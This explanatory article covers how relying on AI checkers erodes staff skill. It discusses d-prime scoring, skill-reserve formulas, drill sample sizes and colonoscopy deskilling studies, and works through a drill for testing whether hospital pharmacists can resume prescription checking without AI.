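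| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

If the checker already catches nearly everything, a more skilled employee adds little on a normal day, so the organisation gets less for its money from the last hour of practice and cuts it. With the best checker, it cuts all practice and keeps only a little training. When that checker fails, the staff are not much better than people with no training for the task, who would catch 12.6% of errors.

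Another cause, according to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), is that a more reliable AI gives workers fewer breakdowns to practise on.

Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation in the simulation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst. During breakdowns alone, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the worst. A manager who cares only about the total should therefore buy the better checker and accept the weak fallback. That is a poor choice if an error during a breakdown does more harm than usual, or if somebody can cause the breakdown. An attacker would strike just after the checker went down, when staff were at their weakest.

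The organisation could instead require staff always to be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker. In the simulation, this rule does not change the combined cost of errors and upkeep with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises that cost by about 15%.

These results are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the settings for illustration. The main result also holds only under certain conditions. If the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (under about 2.3%) and its checker is weak, a better checker can make human skill more valuable. The recovery in the last two columns is probably too quick as well, because training in the simulation starts to help in the next period, which is faster than it helped the Finnish accountants.

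### Scoring people who can cheat by rejecting everything

The percentages above all assume the same rate of false alarms. In a real drill, one reviewer may catch more errors than another simply because she rejects more of everything. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), corrects for this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they reject. The function z gives the point on the bell curve below which a given share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.645.

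Suppose one reviewer rejects 50% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones. Her d′, which measures how well she tells faulty cases from sound ones, is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. Another reviewer rejects 90% of faulty cases but also 45% of sound ones, so his d′ is 1.28 + 0.13 = 1.41. He catches far more errors, but she is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. A reviewer who rejects cases at random has a d′ of zero.

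In this model, the d′² values of independent sources of evidence add up. The intermediate organisation's staff have a d′² of 2.71 and its checker has 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96, which means catching 91.1% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate.

This also gives a test for deference, which an AI-off drill can't detect. Testers score the staff alone, the AI alone, and the two together on comparable cases. Suppose the pair catches only 85% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Their d′² would be about 7.2 instead of 8.96, so they are not using all the evidence. The staff may be accepting the AI's answers without using their own judgement, or they and the AI may be relying on the same clues. The testers would need a reliance drill to tell which. Repeating the AI-alone test on recent work would also show whether the AI was getting worse without anyone noticing, the kind of failure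 that worries Shelby.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

People need some skill in hand when the AI fails, because it goes on fading until retraining or outside help arrives. Gan and Gan measure skill as K, a person's unaided d′² minus what an untrained person would score. Their rule for the amount an organisation needs at the start of an outage is:

K ≥ K*·q^−(L−1)

Here K* is the skill that meets the organisation's standard, q is the share of skill retained each period, and L is the retraining lag in periods.

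In their example, 90% of skill survives each period and new training starts to help after four. Staff who have exactly the required skill when the AI fails will have 90% of it in the next period, then 81%, then 73%. To meet the requirement until new training helps, they have to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372 times the required skill. They need less if they get enough practice from doing the work by hand during the outage, or if training already under way finishes in time.

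The rule describes the day the AI fails, which is unlikely to be the day of the drill. Gan and Gan do not apply it to a timetable of drills, but doing so takes only one more step. Suppose an organisation holds a drill every T periods and staff get no practice in between. In the worst case, the AI fails just before the next drill is due, when skill has already been fading for T periods. The pass mark on the day of the drill therefore has to be:

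K*·q^−(T+L−1)

The table shows what this means for an organisation that must always be able to catch 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the same values of q and L.

| Time until the AI fails | Pass mark, as a multiple of the required skill | Errors staff must catch in the drill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 60% |
| Up to 3 periods | 1.88 | 71% |
| Up to 12 periods | 4.86 | 97% |

If the periods are months, staff who take a yearly drill must catch 97% of errors in it to be sure of catching half of them in a long outage eleven or twelve months later. A pass mark of 50% would show only that they were ready on the day of the drill. If the standard is 90%, the pass mark rises to 99% for a drill every three months and to about one miss in a million for a yearly drill. No drill could confirm so low a miss rate, so an organisation with such a high standard and staff who forget this quickly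 can't rely on a yearly drill.

The formula adds the drill interval to the retraining lag, so shortening either by a month helps equally. Regular practice helps more than either change. If it replaces the skill that fades between drills, the pass mark stays at 1.37 times the requirement however far apart the drills are.

The 90% and the four periods are hypothetical, and the results depend heavily on them. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to estimate forgetting rates from published studies of lost skill and got 2% a week for endoscopists and 0.2% a month for airline pilots. Taken at face value, these rates would make the pass mark for a yearly drill with a four-month lag about 3.7 times the requirement for endoscopists and 1.03 times for pilots.

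Neither rate is reliable enough to set a real pass mark. Each comes from a single result, so any forgetting curve with one adjustable rate would fit it perfectly. The pilots' rate also assumes that they could once do all the tasks they failed, but nobody had tested them earlier. Park and colleagues say their rates vary about 25-fold between fields, but that figure compares a rate per study session with a rate per month. These results show only that an organisation has to measure how fast its own staff lose skill.

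### How many cases, and how many people

A drill can easily be too small to show a decline. According to Gan and Gan, if a person catches half of the faulty cases and has a 5% false-alarm rate, testing them on 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates their d′ with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.25.

The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, so it must reach about 0.69 to be statistically significant. If a person's d′ falls by 0.69 and their false-alarm rate stays the same, they go from catching 50% of errors to catching about 24%. Even then, the second test would have only an even chance of showing a significant fall. For an 80% chance, the person would have to drop to catching about 16%. By then they have lost most of what they knew, and an attentive colleague might have noticed without any test.

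Using more sound cases is a practical way to reduce uncertainty, because they are much easier to find than faulty ones. At a low false-alarm rate, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, so raising their number from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16.

Detecting lost skill from the results of ordinary work takes even larger numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish endoscopists', from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers need about 820 examinations in each period. The Polish study had 795 and 648. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a "signal", a finding that rests on one study or on a design with other possible explanations.

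A Norwegian trial with about three and a half times as many examinations still did not settle the question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after losing access to it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, these seven were no better at the end than at the start. The researchers concluded that the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill.

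This result deserves weight against the Polish one, partly because the doctors had no AI at all in the last phase. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to a fall of about five percentage points, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is still plausible. Their detection rate hadn't risen with AI, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

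The trial also seems to have been too small to reliably detect the change it was planned around, from 30% to 35%. The researchers calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group, but the usual formula gives about 1,375, which the two groups reach only if they are pooled. The trial had roughly an even chance of detecting a real change of that size in the less experienced group, and about a 70% chance in the experienced group, which had more than 1,000 examinations in each phase.

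Individual doctors' results show why a small drill can mislead. One experienced doctor found growths in 36.1% of patients before AI and 28.5% after it, a bigger fall than the Polish average. Another doctor's rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. A clinic that tested only one of them would have confidently concluded that skill had fallen or that it had risen, depending on which doctor it chose, yet both changes could be largely chance.

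Testers also have to decide how many staff to include. Suppose a fifth of a large workforce can no longer do the task at all. A random sample of five has a 67% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵), so there is a one in three chance that everybody passes and the problem stays hidden. With 14 people, the chance of including at least one rises to 96%.

Drill teams have to be chosen at random because managers may not know who is weak. ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* reports a British Standards Institution survey of 1,287 business leaders, 64% of whom thought AI could be helping low-skilled employees hide competence problems. This is their opinion, not a measurement, but they are the people who would choose the drill team.

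### A reversibility test for a hospital pharmacy

Suppose a hospital pharmacy is about to buy an AI system that checks prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. The hospital says that its 30 pharmacists could go back to checking everything themselves. To test this claim, it needs a standard, such as catching 80% of dangerous prescriptions, raising false alarms on no more than 5% of safe ones, and answering urgent requests within an hour. The time limit has to be measured separately, because d′ is calculated only from the rates of catches and false alarms.

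The hospital should run a baseline test before the AI arrives. Experts who don't work in the pharmacy collect a large bank of old prescriptions, agree which are safe, and plant known errors in some of the others. They keep the bank locked away and draw a new random sample for each test, so that the tests are about equally hard and staff can't pass on the answers. Planted errors measure only how well people find errors of that kind, so the bank needs a wide range. A hospital that already has the AI can no longer get a true baseline, but it can start testing now and compare later results with today's.

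The hospital then draws 11 of the 30 pharmacists at random, including new recruits and night staff in the draw. If six of the 30 can no longer do the job, there is a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. The hospital should report results separately for people who joined after the AI was introduced, since they may never have learned.

The 11 pharmacists do their normal work with the AI hidden from them. Each takes as many prescriptions as they would if the whole department had lost the AI, along with the phone calls and interruptions, because the volume of work swamped the hospital laboratory in 2016. The AI still runs in the background and flags anything the pharmacist missed before the drug leaves the pharmacy. Staff may work a little less carefully if they know this, but without the check the drill would put patients at risk.

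The testers plant five errors in each pharmacist's queue per shift, under the names of invented patients. Over 20 shifts, that makes 100 errors for each pharmacist and 1,100 for the team. The team's detection rate would then be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less accurate because pharmacists differ. Each person's score could be off by about 8 points, so it is accurate enough to identify someone who needs help, but not to rank people.

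The test should last as long as the department would have to manage alone, such as a month if it takes that long to bring in agency pharmacists who can do the work. If the only help available is retraining that takes a year, no hospital will run the test for that long. It would have to run the longest test it can and admit that it is guessing about the rest. Either way, comparing the last week with the first shows whether people are speeding up with practice or wearing out.

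Nobody in the test should use another AI tool. The hospital can block them on its computers, but phones are harder to control, and some participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial runs used AI even when told not to. The testers should also switch off any other software that would fail at the same time as the AI. Gan and Gan point out that a person and a second AI may both rely on the same faulty reference material, so a hospital shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

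After three months, the hospital repeats the test with a new random draw of pharmacists and new cases, before any refresher training. If skill fades by 2% a month and agency staff can take over after a month, the hospital needs a pass mark of 82% for quarterly tests and 87% for yearly ones to meet the 80% standard. It can estimate how fast skill fades by comparing its pharmacists' scores over time with records of how much they practised. Chance errors in the first score make skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to check the other.

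If scores fell, the hospital would know it had a problem, but not necessarily that the AI caused it. Staff might have had a difficult winter, for example. To find the cause, researchers would have to introduce the AI to different teams in random order, as Gan and Gan recommend and as the Polish centres could have done.

Failing a drill must lead to some follow-up, or managers will just file the result. A pharmacist who does badly could have a period of supervised checking, as lapsed reactor operators do, and then a retest on different errors. Her score should stay out of decisions on pay and promotion, since the missile officers cheated on their tests when promotion depended on perfect scores.

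If the whole team fails, the hospital should let the AI do less until people have caught up. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed method for managing teams that work with AI, deliberately makes an AI's independence easier to reduce than to increase. The AI is given more independence only after several rounds of good results, but loses some as soon as the team can't check its work properly. Any team member can reduce it without asking permission. Nobody has tested the method in a real organisation, and Bara expects planted errors to be among the first things a busy team drops. Shelby would treat the discovery that a fallback doesn't work as a serious finding, and he argues that a senior manager should answer for it.

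While it retrains people, the hospital can also have staff reject more prescriptions and ask a doctor to confirm them. In the simulation, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% increased the share of errors caught at the start of a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best checker. In a real hospital, staff would have to phone doctors about one safe prescription in five, and the doctors might soon stop answering.

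### When the old task no longer needs doing

One objection to these drills is that people give up skills all the time, and usually should. Satellite navigation has made most drivers worse at finding their way, as Rinta-Kahila mentions in Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, but nobody proposes making them practise map-reading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats handing over a task as harmless if the machine is reliable and the skill matters only in a few situations. Testing whether people can take back every such task would waste a lot of their time.

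The objection is right about many tasks, but it doesn't apply to an organisation that names its staff as the fallback. If a hospital tells its regulator that pharmacists will check prescriptions when the AI is down, those pharmacists still need the skill to do it. The hospital can either test that claim or drop it and make another plan.

The pharmacy may also need to preserve only part of the old job. During an outage, pharmacists could check just the most dangerous drugs by hand and let the low-risk ones through, which would give them much less to practise and shorten the drill. Practice on simulated cases may maintain their skill as well as routine work does, but a later test would need to confirm this.

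A harder version of the objection is that the AI may become so much better than people that their checking is pointless. Bara replies that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. A programmer who couldn't invent a fast sorting method can still see whether a list is in order. He admits that some AI work will be beyond any available person, and that better automatic tests would then be more useful than a token human check. In that case a second, independent AI is probably the better fallback, and it is much simpler to test, by switching over to it and measuring the results.

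Two AIs can back each other up only if they don't fail together, and the near-simultaneous outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in September 2026 are a reason to check whether they would.

If pharmacists keep passing their tests for two or three years with hardly any practice, the skill fades slowly and the hospital can test less often. If they need more and more training to stay up to standard, the hospital can compare that training with another plan. Most companies seem not to have got this far. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* reports a survey by Boston Consulting Group in which half of more than 70 senior executives said critical skills were eroding in their organisations. According to the firm, only one company in ten has a plan to deal with this.

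David Martin, who leads the firm's work on people and organisation, suggests that employees take a week's holiday from AI every quarter to prove they can manage without it. Like the AI-free days his colleagues recommend, this proves little unless somebody assesses the work. A hospital that doesn't want to pay for that assessment should stop listing its pharmacists as a fallback.
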